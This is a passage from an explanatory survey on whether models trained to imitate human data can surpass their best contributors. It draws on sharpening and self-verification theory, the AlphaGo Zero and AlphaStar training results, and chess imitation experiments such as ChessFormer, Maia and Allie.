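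This weakens the ceiling argument's step from what writers know to what a model can learn from their text. Writers may follow patterns they have never noticed, much as the Game of Life's rules produce objects that the rules don't describe. But this does not overturn Proposition 1, which is about a model's outputs. A model could contain far more structure than its experts used and still play the average of their moves. Finzi and colleagues also stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, whether or not that structure is useful for a given task. AlphaZero could use the results of its games to separate useful structure from the rest.

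### Sharpening

A model can also train on its own outputs. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can make the information a model already has easier to use, which the paper calls sharpening. The paper accepts that a model cannot create information it lacks, since a theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that processing data cannot add information about where the data came from.

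The idea relies on the fact that checking a response is much easier than searching for the best one. A program can compute the probability that a model gives to a complete response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so a fast general method for it would also solve many other famously difficult problems quickly.

Choosing the most probable token at each step, as a model does at temperature zero, can miss the most probable response. Suppose that a response has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, ten tokens are equally likely, so each response that starts with A has a probability of 0.06. After B, one token has a probability of 0.9, so that response has a probability of 0.36. The model starts with A and misses a response that is six times as probable as the one it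 gives.

In the simplest form of sharpening, the model generates N responses to each prompt, and a program keeps the one with the highest probability under the original model. The model then trains on these responses by ordinary next-token prediction. The aim is for the new model to give the original's most probable response with probability at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. A probability above one half is enough, because choosing the most probable token at each step will then produce that response.

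The cost depends on a quantity that Huang and colleagues call coverage:

C = E[ 1 / π(y*|x) ]

Here π(y*|x) is the probability that the original model gives to its most probable response, and C is roughly how many responses the model has to generate before that one appears. C is about 3 in the example with A and B, and a million if the response has a probability of one in a million. Theorem 3.1 shows that, for some classes of model, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to C/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. Theorem 4.1 shows that the simple method comes close to this lower bound if the new model can represent the distribution of the responses kept.

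Huang and colleagues also analyze reinforcement learning in which the reward is the logarithm of the original model's probability for a response. A penalty of strength β keeps the new model close to the original. The optimal new model raises the original probability of each complete response to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales, so sharpening is equivalent to low-temperature sampling over whole responses. Theorem 4.3 shows that a version that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid the dependence on C if the class of models has enough structure to make exploration efficient and the most probable response is clearly more probable than the second.

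None of these theorems involves correct answers. They guarantee that sharpening favors the responses the model already makes most probable, and in the position with one tempting move, it would reduce the chance of the best move from 40 percent to zero. Huang and colleagues tested whether probable responses tend to be right, using mathematics, logic and science questions and several small models, most of them assistants rather than base models. In each combination of model and task that they examined, correct responses tended to have higher probabilities than incorrect ones. Picking the most probable of 50 responses was always more accurate than sampling one at temperature 1, but not always more accurate than choosing the most probable token at each step, as a model does at temperature zero. Drawing more samples sometimes lowered accuracy, partly because short responses have higher probabilities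 and leave less room for reasoning. When Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini trained on its own most probable responses, its accuracy rose by 19 percent, relative to temperature zero, on a set of hard mathematics problems and by less than 2 percent on elementary ones.

Sharpening can take a model past its best contributor in the same way that a low temperature can. It draws on the information in the model, which differs from what people have written. A long response combines thousands of token choices, so a model may give some small probability to a correct proof that nobody has written down. Sharpening could in principle bring out such a proof. In practice coverage limits this, because a proof with a probability of one in 10³⁰ will never turn up in a sample.

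*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of reasoning from one answer to a whole set. Suppose a model answers three separate questions by saying that Ann is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cal, and Cal is taller than Ann. Each answer may be the most probable one to its own question, but the three together are very improbable. Coherence is the logarithm of their joint probability, which is the probability of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Raising coherence would change at least one of the three answers.

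Qiu and colleagues' Theorem 5.5 concerns methods that learn from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones, and that prefer answers with a short description. It shows that the best guarantee on worst-case accuracy comes from measuring description length with the probabilities closest to those of the process that generated the data. They argue that a pretrained language model is the best available approximation to that process, so the supervision that seems to be missing happened during pretraining. Accuracy in the theorem means agreement with the process that generated the data. If a model learned a false belief from human text, and the belief fits well with everything else people wrote, making the model's answers more coherent would not remove it.

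### The generation-verification gap

A model can judge its answers directly instead of using probability. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which a model produces many answers, marks each one as good or bad, and trains on those it marked as good. The paper defines the generation-verification gap as the average score of the answers marked as good minus the average score of all the answers.

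Suppose a model is right 40 percent of the time, and when it checks its answers, it approves 80 percent of the right ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. It then approves 32 + 12 = 44 percent of all its answers. Of the approved answers, 73 percent are right, so the gap between their accuracy and the model's overall accuracy is 33 percentage points. If it approved right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero. If it approved 60 percent of the right ones and 90 percent of the wrong ones, only 31 percent of the approved answers would be right, and training on them would make the model worse.

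The improvement from one round of training is at least the gap minus an error term, which measures how far the new model falls short of the filtered answers. This inequality follows almost directly from the definitions. It is useful because it separates three possible failures: the answers may vary too little, the judgments may be uninformative, or the training may not reproduce the filtered answers.

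Song and colleagues measured the gap on base models, so their results bear directly on how much a text predictor can improve on its own. With almost every method of checking, the smallest models had no positive gap on mathematics. With some methods, larger models achieved a greater share of the possible improvement, and this share rose steadily with pretraining computation. On trivia questions, the gap was close to zero at every size. Alibaba's largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 percent correctly and gained less than one percentage point from checking, presumably because recognizing the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is easy in principle, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 9 to 26 percent but did not improve the smaller Qwen-2 models.

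The improvement also does not last. On elementary mathematics, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same speed in small and large models. Meanwhile, the share of problems that a model solved at least once in many attempts fell. Song and colleagues suggest that a model fails to recognize some of its rare correct answers, so training removes them. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in longer runs that use a majority vote as the reward, performance rises at first and then suddenly collapses.

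Newer work also finds that a model's ability affects how well it can teach itself. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A model with four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) taught itself to get better at puzzles with two or three people, but could not progress to puzzles with six to eight without being given the correct answers. A one-billion-parameter model often made correct solutions wrong when revising them. Other researchers have improved models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters in similar ways, so there is no fixed minimum size.

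A model with a positive gap can surpass its best contributor, but only on questions where it recognizes good answers better than it produces them. The definition of the gap doesn't limit either ability to human level. The evidence that the gap closes after a few rounds is a better reason to doubt that a model could keep improving this way indefinitely.

### What a verifier adds

An outside check can supply information the model lacks. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a skeptical paper about self-improvement, gives an example in which a learner tries to recover a hidden rule over repeated rounds. When the learner trained only on its own outputs, its accuracy hardly changed. With independent checks on randomly chosen cases, its accuracy reached 99 percent, 45 percentage points higher. The size of the difference depends heavily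 on the setup, because each check revealed something about the hidden rule that the learner could not have worked out alone.

Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, prove that an imitator can fall behind a learner that gets rewards, even when the imitator has correct solutions to copy. They compare two ways of improving a base model that may use up to H tokens per problem. A verifier-free method imitates n correct solutions from an expert. A verifier-based method sees no expert solutions, but gets rewards for n of the base model's own attempts. The reward is 0 for each token until the attempt reaches a correct solution and 1 for each token after that, so a model scores higher by solving more problems or solving them in fewer tokens.

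The theorem requires the base model to meet two conditions. It must be heterogeneous, meaning roughly that its attempts at a problem vary widely in how quickly they reach the answer. It must also be anti-concentrated, meaning that on every problem it has a reasonable chance of producing an attempt that scores clearly above its own average. The expert is the best-scoring model within a fixed statistical distance of the base model.

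Theorem 5.4 shows that, in the worst case, any verifier-free method falls short of the expert by at least an amount proportional to H/√n. Under Theorem 5.7, a simple verifier-based method falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/n. Leaving out constants and logarithms, these amounts are 100 and 1 if both H and n are 10,000, and 1,000 and 1 if both are a million. Theorem 5.8 combines the two results to show that the gap between the two methods grows as √H when n grows in step with H. The imitator does badly because it has to copy many different styles of solution, including slow ones, and gets no information about which features make a solution efficient. In a toy problem with a small language model, Setlur and colleagues found that the gap widened as they increased H and n together.

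This is a worst-case result, so imitation can still work well on some tasks, such as those where the expert's solutions are all much alike. The theorem is about how efficiently a model learns to use what it can already sometimes do. It compares both methods with an expert close to the base model, not with the best human, so it does not establish any of the three kinds of "beyond".

Setlur and colleagues also use the term "verifier-free" unusually, because it includes learners that copy solutions a program selected for being correct, as in Self-Taught Reasoner. By the definition of an external objective metric, these learners have already had help from one. The theorem therefore separates learners that see only successful attempts from learners that see how well each attempt did, rather than learners without an external check from learners with one.

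## The record of game engines trained on human moves and by self-play

Theorems about imitators and verifiers describe idealized learners. The closest thing to a direct comparison of real ones comes from Go, where DeepMind trained networks on human moves and on the results of games, then played the programs against each other. People on both sides of the argument about imitation still cite the main experiments, which date from 2015 to 2017.

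### From predicting moves to winning games

AlphaGo first learned by imitating human players. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network on about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs. The network learned to predict the player's next move from each position, much as a language model learns to predict the next token. It predicted 57.0 percent of moves correctly in games it had not seen, compared with 44.4 percent for the best result from any other research group.

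The researchers then copied the network and trained the copy by reinforcement learning. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After one day and 1.28 million games, the copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points.

Each network picked a move from its probabilities without looking ahead, so the gain came from training rather than search. The new network also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. An earlier network trained only on human moves won 11 percent of its games against Pachi.

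### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero used search during training as well as during play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that starts from a network with random settings:

1. The network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move, along with a value between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.
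2. A tree search runs 1,600 simulations from that position. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates this position, and the search adds the result to the running average for each move along the line.
3. The program plays a move, favoring those that the simulations visited most.
4. When the game ends, the program applies the rules to find the winner.
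5. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's visit counts, and its values closer to the actual results.
6. The updated network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55 percent, it generates the next games.

At each point in a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the move's average value so far, P is the probability the network gave it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c is a constant. The search tries moves with a high P early, but tries them less often if they lead to positions that look bad.

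Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.4, but the positions after A have an average value of −0.5 and those after B +0.5. If c is 1, about 1,577 of the 1,600 simulations try B. The search therefore recommends B with a probability of about 0.99, and training moves the network's own probability for B toward that figure. Researchers call tree search a policy improvement step because it turns the network's first guesses into better moves for the network to copy.

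The copying uses cross-entropy loss, as language models do. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π × ln(p)

where v is the predicted value, z is +1 or −1 depending on who won, π is the search's probability for a move, p is the network's, and the sum runs over all moves. The second term would be the ordinary loss for imitating people if π came from human players. AlphaGo Zero is also an imitator, then, but it imitates a stronger version of itself.

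Only the first term depends on who won. If the network gives a position a value of +0.5 and the player loses, the error is (−1 − 0.5)², or 2.25, and training lowers the value. Better values lead the search to better moves, which the network learns to copy. Without the results of games, the search would have little basis for correcting the network's wrong values.

### The same network trained on human games

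AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, after 36 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture as the self-play network on human games. It predicted 54.3 percent of the moves in a separate collection of professional games, while the self-play network predicted 49.0 percent. Yet the self-play program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting from random moves. The difference between the two training targets would suggest this combination of weaker prediction and stronger play.

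The self-play network predicted the winners of the professional games better, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. These figures come from the paper's data tables, but a sentence in its main text says the self-play network was worse.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of learning from wins and losses. The human-trained network also learned to predict who won the games in its training data, which gave it some information about results, but its training could not test moves the players had avoided. The self-play network also had a supply of new games and learned to copy the improved moves that search found.

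Self-play produced knowledge that people lacked. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences (joseki) and later favored variations unknown to professionals. It also learned about ladders, a simple kind of capturing chase across the board, only late in its training, whereas human beginners learn about them early.

### What search, fresh games and equal opponents added

A larger AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days on 29 million games. The table compares its rating with those of earlier versions. The first three ratings come from the 2016 paper and the rest from the 2017 paper, which anchored its scale to the earlier results.

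| Program | Trained on | Search during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's first network | Human moves | No | 1,517 |
| The same network with search | Human moves | Yes | 2,416 |
| Full AlphaGo on one machine | Human moves and self-play | Yes | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network | Self-play | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human moves and self-play | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human moves and self-play | Yes | 4,858 |
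| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play | Yes | 5,185 |

Search added about 900 rating points to a network that had only imitated people. To judge a position, this version of AlphaGo played the game out to the end with a faster network, also trained on human moves, and used the rules to see who won. It therefore had an external measure of success while playing, though not while training. It was strong enough to beat every earlier Go program, the best of which was rated 1,929, but was still weaker than Fan Hui, the European champion, who was rated 2,908. Adding a network that had learned from self-play to judge positions added another 474 points.

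Search raised the rating of AlphaGo Zero's network by 2,130 Elo points. Without search, the network rated 3,055, slightly above Fan Hui and well below the best professionals, so its superhuman play depended on looking ahead. Even the rating without search was partly due to search, because the network had trained by copying the search's moves.

In 2016, the network trained only on human moves guided AlphaGo's search better than the stronger network from self-play did. Silver and colleagues suggest this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Variety helps because the network guiding a search has to propose moves worth checking, even if many of them turn out to be wrong.

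New games mattered most for learning to judge positions. When AlphaGo's developers trained a network to predict winners from human games, it memorized the games. Its error was 0.19 on games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. They then generated 30 million games by self-play and trained on one position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. A better-designed network the next year avoided most of this memorization even when trained on human games, so a limited supply of games made learning harder but did not prevent it.

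An evenly matched opponent makes each result more informative. A beginner who always loses to a champion gets the same reward whatever they play. If a player wins with probability x, the variance of the result is proportional to x × (1 − x), which is 0.25 for equal players and about 0.01 for a player who wins 99 percent of the time. Self-play keeps the two sides closely matched without anyone finding new opponents. The Go papers don't measure how much this close matching alone contributes to the engines' improvement.

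It is also unclear how much human data held the earlier programs back. Silver and Hassabis attribute AlphaGo Zero's strength to its freedom from the limits of human knowledge. AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games, lost to Zero 89 games to 11. But Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the human games may not explain the whole gap. Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0, so starting from human games did not hold it to human level once it could learn from the results of its own games.

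### Go without tree search

*Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) tests whether self-play needs search. It trains a program, QZero, that never looks ahead in training or in play. QZero's network estimates how well each possible move will turn out. After a move, training adjusts the estimate toward the negative of the opponent's expected result from the new position, because one player's gain is the other's loss. At the end of the game, training uses the actual result instead. QZero stores about 150 million past moves and keeps learning from them, which is the "experience replay" of the title.

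The first three attempts failed. The network learned almost entirely from its own meaningless estimates and ended up giving every move the same value. Liu and Wang then added an initial training stage in which the network learned directly from who won each game, and all three new attempts succeeded.

After five months of training on seven graphics cards, QZero reached 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, on a Go website. Liu and Wang estimate its rating at 2,000 to 2,100 and call it comparable to AlphaGo without search, which they rate at about 2,200. But AlphaGo's human-trained network had a rating of only 1,517 in the 2016 tournament. If 1,517 is right, QZero surpassed that network without using human games or search. The comparison is rough because QZero has a deeper network and its rating was converted from the website's ranks.

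These results show that a program can learn to play Go well from the outcomes of games alone, without search, but not that it can become superhuman this way. QZero is about 1,000 points below AlphaGo Zero's network without search, and at least 1,500 below the best professionals, whom Liu and Wang place at 3,600 to 3,800. But its progress had not leveled off, and it had very little computing power. AlphaZero, the version of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi, used 5,000 specialized chips just to generate games, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*.

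### StarCraft, where self-play needed human data

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of what the other is doing. A player has up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions in a game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a program that first imitated people and then learned from winning.

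The imitation stage used 971,000 recorded games by players rated above 3,500, roughly the top 22 percent. The developers then trained the program further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. The resulting imitators averaged a rating of 3,699, better than 84 percent of players but close to the bottom of the range they had learned from. One likely reason is that small errors add up over thousands of actions, until the program faces situations that the human players never got into. The developers also wanted varied play from this stage more than strong play, so it is not a fair test of how well an imitator could play.

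After 44 days of reinforcement learning, AlphaStar's three final agents, one for each playable race, had ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835, above 99.8 percent of ranked players. These ratings don't show that the agents could beat the best professionals, and one professional who praised AlphaStar said he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

Ordinary self-play wasn't enough to get this far, because an agent can cycle between strategies without improving. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where a program that plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, and then back to rock. DeepMind instead trained a league of agents. The main agents tried to beat all the others, including past versions, while agents called exploiters looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the whole league.

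Human data was also essential. In a simplified version of the game with one map and one match-up, Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of using it:

| Training | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

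This scale is separate from the players' ratings, and a program that never acts scores 0. Without human data, reinforcement learning did worse than the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, which scored 418. An agent that acts at random will almost never complete the thousands of steps needed to build an air force and use it well, so it is unlikely to discover that air forces can win. The agents learned from human games which strategies were worth trying, and learned to play them better from the results of their own games. The run without human data was limited in length, so learning from scratch may still be possible, but the result shows that having a clear winner in each game isn't enough to make it practical.

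### Where engines stand now

In 2017, AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training. It then played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none, although it examined only 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million.

Stockfish has since regained the lead, partly by learning from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on AlphaZero's method. Its developers trained version 14's network on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish itself. That version was at least 400 Elo points stronger than a leading engine of 2016. By version 18, Stockfish's training system could handle more than 100 billion of Leela's positions. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 and consistently takes first place in engine championships.

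Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, learned much of how it evaluates positions by imitation, yet it plays far better than any human. This is possible because it was trained to imitate engines rather than people, including Leela, whose evaluations come from the results of games. Stockfish also combines what it has learned with its own very fast search.

### What makes board games suitable

Go and chess have exact rules, so a program can list every legal move and compute the position each one leads to. This allows a tree search to look ahead.

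A simulated game also takes only computing time, and a terrible move does no damage, so AlphaGo Zero could play 29 million games and learn from its mistakes. A medical researcher learning by trial and error would have to wait months or years for each result, and some of the errors would hurt people.

Every game has an unambiguous end, though in Go the developers had to choose suitable scoring rules and limit the length of games. Under the usual human rules, the score isn't well defined if play stops before the borders of each player's territory are settled. People resolve this by agreement, but a program playing millions of games can't rely on people to do this. Silver and colleagues therefore used rules that give a definite score to any final position, and stopped any game that reached 722 moves.

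Finally, the two players in a zero-sum game such as Go have opposed aims, because one player's reward is always the negative of the other's. Two copies of a program therefore can't both gain by agreeing to play badly, as a writer and a lenient judge might. Each copy is also rewarded for exploiting the other's mistakes, so the task gets harder as the program improves. Mathematics with a proof checker has exact rules, attempts that take little compute, and a definite verdict, but no opponent. Theorems don't get harder as the prover improves, so someone or something has to keep supplying new problems at the right level.

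## Controlled experiments with models trained only to imitate

Some chess programs learn mainly by predicting the moves that people made, not by playing against themselves. They are a good test of whether a model can surpass the people it imitates, because researchers can cap the skill of the players in the training data.

### ChessFormer

Zhang and colleagues tested their propositions this way with ChessFormer, a set of transformers (the kind of neural network behind most language models) with 50 million parameters each. They took their data from about a billion games played in 2023 on Lichess, a free chess website. ChessFormer 1000, ChessFormer 1300 and ChessFormer 1500 each trained only on games by players rated up to the number in the model's name.

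Each game in the training data is a line of text that starts with moves such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6" and ends with the result. The models learned to predict this text one character at a time, without seeing a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They can attempt illegal moves, and a model that fails to produce a legal move in five attempts loses the game.

Zhang and colleagues rated the models by playing them against Stockfish at three reduced levels. They first ran these levels on Lichess for several hundred games against bots, which gave them ratings of 1,552, 1,842 and 2,142, with margins of 45 to 59 points. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level at each of several temperatures, from 0.001 (practically zero) to 1.5.

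At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached ratings of about 1,500, although the paper elsewhere puts ChessFormer 1000 nearer 1,450. Even at 1,450, ChessFormer 1000 would have an expected score of about 0.93 against a player at its cap, 450 points below. Both models therefore meet the middle standard of being better than the best contributor. They beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap.

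The ratings are indirect because they depend on Stockfish's ratings, which depend on the bots' ratings. A rating cap is also only a rough cap on skill, because a fast-improving player's rating lags behind their play. These problems matter more for ChessFormer 1300's lead of about 200 points than for ChessFormer 1000's lead of 450 or more.

### Where the improvement came from

Zhang and colleagues think weak players often play reasonably well until they blunder at a critical moment, so a majority vote should help most at those moments.

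To check this, they had ChessFormer 1000 play 100 games at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest Stockfish level. For every move it made, they also drew 100 moves at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8 to 40.0 percent. The gain was small in most positions but more than 5 percentage points in some. In one example, White has pinned Black's rook to the queen, and all but one of Black's moves lose heavily. Lowering the temperature concentrates the model's choices on the remaining move.

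The uneven gains fit the explanation, but they don't prove that a few critical positions decided the games. A model makes about 38 moves per game, so an average gain of two percentage points per move could also add up.

Zhang and colleagues attribute ChessFormer 1500's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. They measured how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves in common positions, and found less variety in the datasets with higher rating caps. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 is like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player in this way.

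The evidence for this is thin. The measure covers only positions that came up more than 100 times, so it leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. It also shows how much players' moves vary, not whether their mistakes cancel out. And with only three datasets, anything else that changes with the players' ratings would fit the results equally well.

All three models may also have stopped near 1,500 because a small network that isn't given the board position can't play better than that. Badanin (2026) retested one of them in *CHSM8*, a report on a newer chess model, and found some evidence against this. On a scale based on Stockfish's strength settings, which isn't comparable with Lichess ratings, ChessFormer 1500 scored 1,733 and Chess-GPT, another network of the same size that takes games as characters, scored 1,873. Size alone therefore doesn't explain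 why ChessFormer 1500 stopped where it did. Badanin's results don't cover ChessFormer 1000 or 1300, so they neither confirm nor refute the main finding.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation with five artificial experts who sorted points into ten classes. The student model beat all five when the experts disagreed a lot and the temperature was low. But the simulation increased disagreement by adding noise to the experts' judgments, which also made the experts worse and so easier to beat. In a separate test on reading-comprehension questions, lower temperatures improved the scores of ordinary language models. This shows that low temperature removes some errors from text models too, but the test did not compare the models with the people whose writing they had learned from.

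### Maia and the mistakes that players share

Four years before ChessFormer, *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks. Each was trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in a single 100-point rating band, from 1,100–1,199 up to 1,900–1,999. The networks take the board and the last few moves as input, do not look ahead, and play at temperature zero.

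The 2020 paper measures how well Maia predicts human moves, and the best networks are right about 53 percent of the time. The evidence for playing strength comes from bots that play on Lichess. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that each Maia plays above the rating band it was trained on, and compares Maia 1100 to a committee of 1,100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

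Other sources also show that Maia 1100 plays better than the players it learned from. The book *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives its rating in blitz (fast games) as 1,487, almost 300 points above the top of its band. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller lead, with Maia performing at 1,251 against players rated around 1,100.

The evidence on Maia 1900 conflicts. One Lichess user, mullerrj, reported that the bot was rated 1,728 in slow games, below its band. *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, a blog post by another player, reports that the 1100 and 1900 bots' ratings were within 200 points of each other. On 20,552 chess puzzles, the two networks performed almost equally well, at 1,336 and 1,363. But when Zhang, Jacob and colleagues matched Maia against players rated around 2,500, it performed at 2,138, above the highest band.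 The tests used different opponents and time limits, so it is unclear whether Maia 1900 is better than the players whose games it was trained on. If it isn't, Maia shows the same pattern as ChessFormer, where a model trained to imitate weak players outperforms them, but one trained to imitate stronger players does not.

Maia also provides evidence that players share some mistakes, which a vote cannot correct. The University of Toronto (2020), where the project is based, reports that Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter of the time when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away the queen. Nobody could predict blunders this well if weak players played like strong ones except for random mistakes. Anderson and colleagues give an example of a tempting wrong move that the networks predict players stop choosing at a rating of around 1,500.

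McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg adapted Maia's design from Leela Chess Zero. They note that Leela can go from random moves to a superhuman rating of 3,000 by playing 12 million games against itself. Training on the same number of human games produced a bot rated around 1,500. Leela's rating is higher partly because it looks ahead when it plays.

### Simulated experts

Researchers can't control which human players know what, or whose mistakes overlap. To get that control, Abreu and colleagues invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. For example, someone called Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. Because the facts are fictional, a language model cannot have learned them earlier from real text.

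In the first experiment, each simulated expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held a randomly chosen false belief about each of the rest. The experts wrote short paragraphs about what they believed, and GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained on them. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

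On a typical fact, about 20 experts answer correctly and the other 80 give a variety of wrong answers, so the correct answer is usually still the most common.

This works much less well with few experts. Suppose there are three, each knowing 20 percent of the facts, and they never give the same wrong answer. At least two of them know a given fact with probability 0.104, and exactly one knows it with probability 0.384. When only one knows it, the three answers tie, so the model is right a third of the time. Its accuracy is 0.104 + 0.384/3, or about 23 percent, compared with 20 percent for one expert. If the experts' false beliefs were identical, this gain would disappear.

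The second experiment tests skill selection. Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and had each expert know more about some clusters than others. Each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts overall. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy, and it did better the more the experts kept to subjects they knew. But even the least disciplined experts wrote about facts in clusters they knew perfectly five times as often as about facts in clusters they knew nothing about, and people on the internet may be less selective than that.

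Both experiments meet the middle standard because the model beats every expert, but for each question, at least one expert already knew the answer. A further experiment tested whether a model can give answers that no expert knew. Each expert knew one cluster of facts and made no mistakes, and the test questions combined facts from two clusters. One such question would be who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, when one expert knows the place and another knows who governs it.

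The model was Meta's Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. It correctly answered almost all questions about single facts, but only 34 percent of those that combined two experts' knowledge. Always guessing the most common answer of the right type would have scored 20 percent. Training on more varied phrasings of the facts raised the score to 37 percent. The model scored over 60 percent when it wrote down the intermediate step (the place of death) before answering.

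This meets the most demanding standard in its milder form, but the model often failed to combine two facts it had learned. Abreu and colleagues' theoretical argument assumes a strict bias toward simple solutions. With that bias, the model would have learned to combine facts once its training data had as many examples of combined facts as single facts, plus a fixed overhead. The data had 80,000 such examples, well above the 54,500 single facts, yet the model got most of the questions wrong. Its bias toward simple solutions therefore seems much weaker than the argument assumes.

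### Strong players and the results of their games

Low temperature seems to help less when the players in the data are strong. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues trained the model Allie on 91 million Lichess games by players of all levels. Allie is given both players' ratings at the start of a game, so a user can ask it to play like someone rated 2,500. When asked to play at that level against opponents of about the same strength, it performed at a rating of 2,136 at temperature 1 and 2,260 when it always played its most probable move. The lower temperature added 124 points but left Allie 240 points below the players it was imitating.

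Badanin found something similar after training a model further on the games of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion. The model's rating went from 1,890 to 1,903, which is within the margin of error. A likely reason is that strong players look many moves ahead, but the record shows only the move they chose. A network that picks its move in a single step would need to find the same move without doing that calculation.

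Unlike most text, game records include a result. Each game in ChessFormer's training text ends with one, so the experiment was not completely free of an external measure of success. The effect is probably small, because the result takes up a few characters out of hundreds and comes after the moves, so the model can't use it to predict them. But to predict the result, the model has to learn to judge who is winning, and this could improve its moves. Zhang and colleagues found that ChessFormer's internal representations tend to group positions by how decisive they are. They did not train a version without results for comparison, so the size of the effect is unknown. Like ChessFormer, Maia learned to predict the winner as well as the next move.

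Allie shows how useful recorded results can be. It learned to estimate who will win from each position using only the results of human games. Its estimates predicted results about as well as Stockfish did after examining a million positions. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues then used these estimates to guide a small tree search, with more simulations in positions where a person would think for longer. With an average of 50 simulations per move, Allie performed at a rating of 2,528 against players rated around 2,500. With exactly 50 simulations for every move, it performed at only 2,318.

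Allie learned to match very strong players from human games alone, but it needed the games' recorded results and a search that applies the rules of chess. It did not clearly surpass the best players in its data.

### A superhuman teacher

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind show what a model can achieve by imitating a stronger player than the humans, the chess engine Stockfish. Like Zhang and colleagues, they took positions from ordinary Lichess games. But they ignored the moves that people had played and used Stockfish to evaluate every legal move for 50 milliseconds each. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which would have taken about 24 years to run one at a time.

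A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these evaluations. In play, it rates each legal move and picks the highest-rated one without looking ahead. Stockfish helps only in positions that are already overwhelmingly won, because the network sometimes plays aimlessly in them instead of finishing the game. On Lichess, the network reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level.

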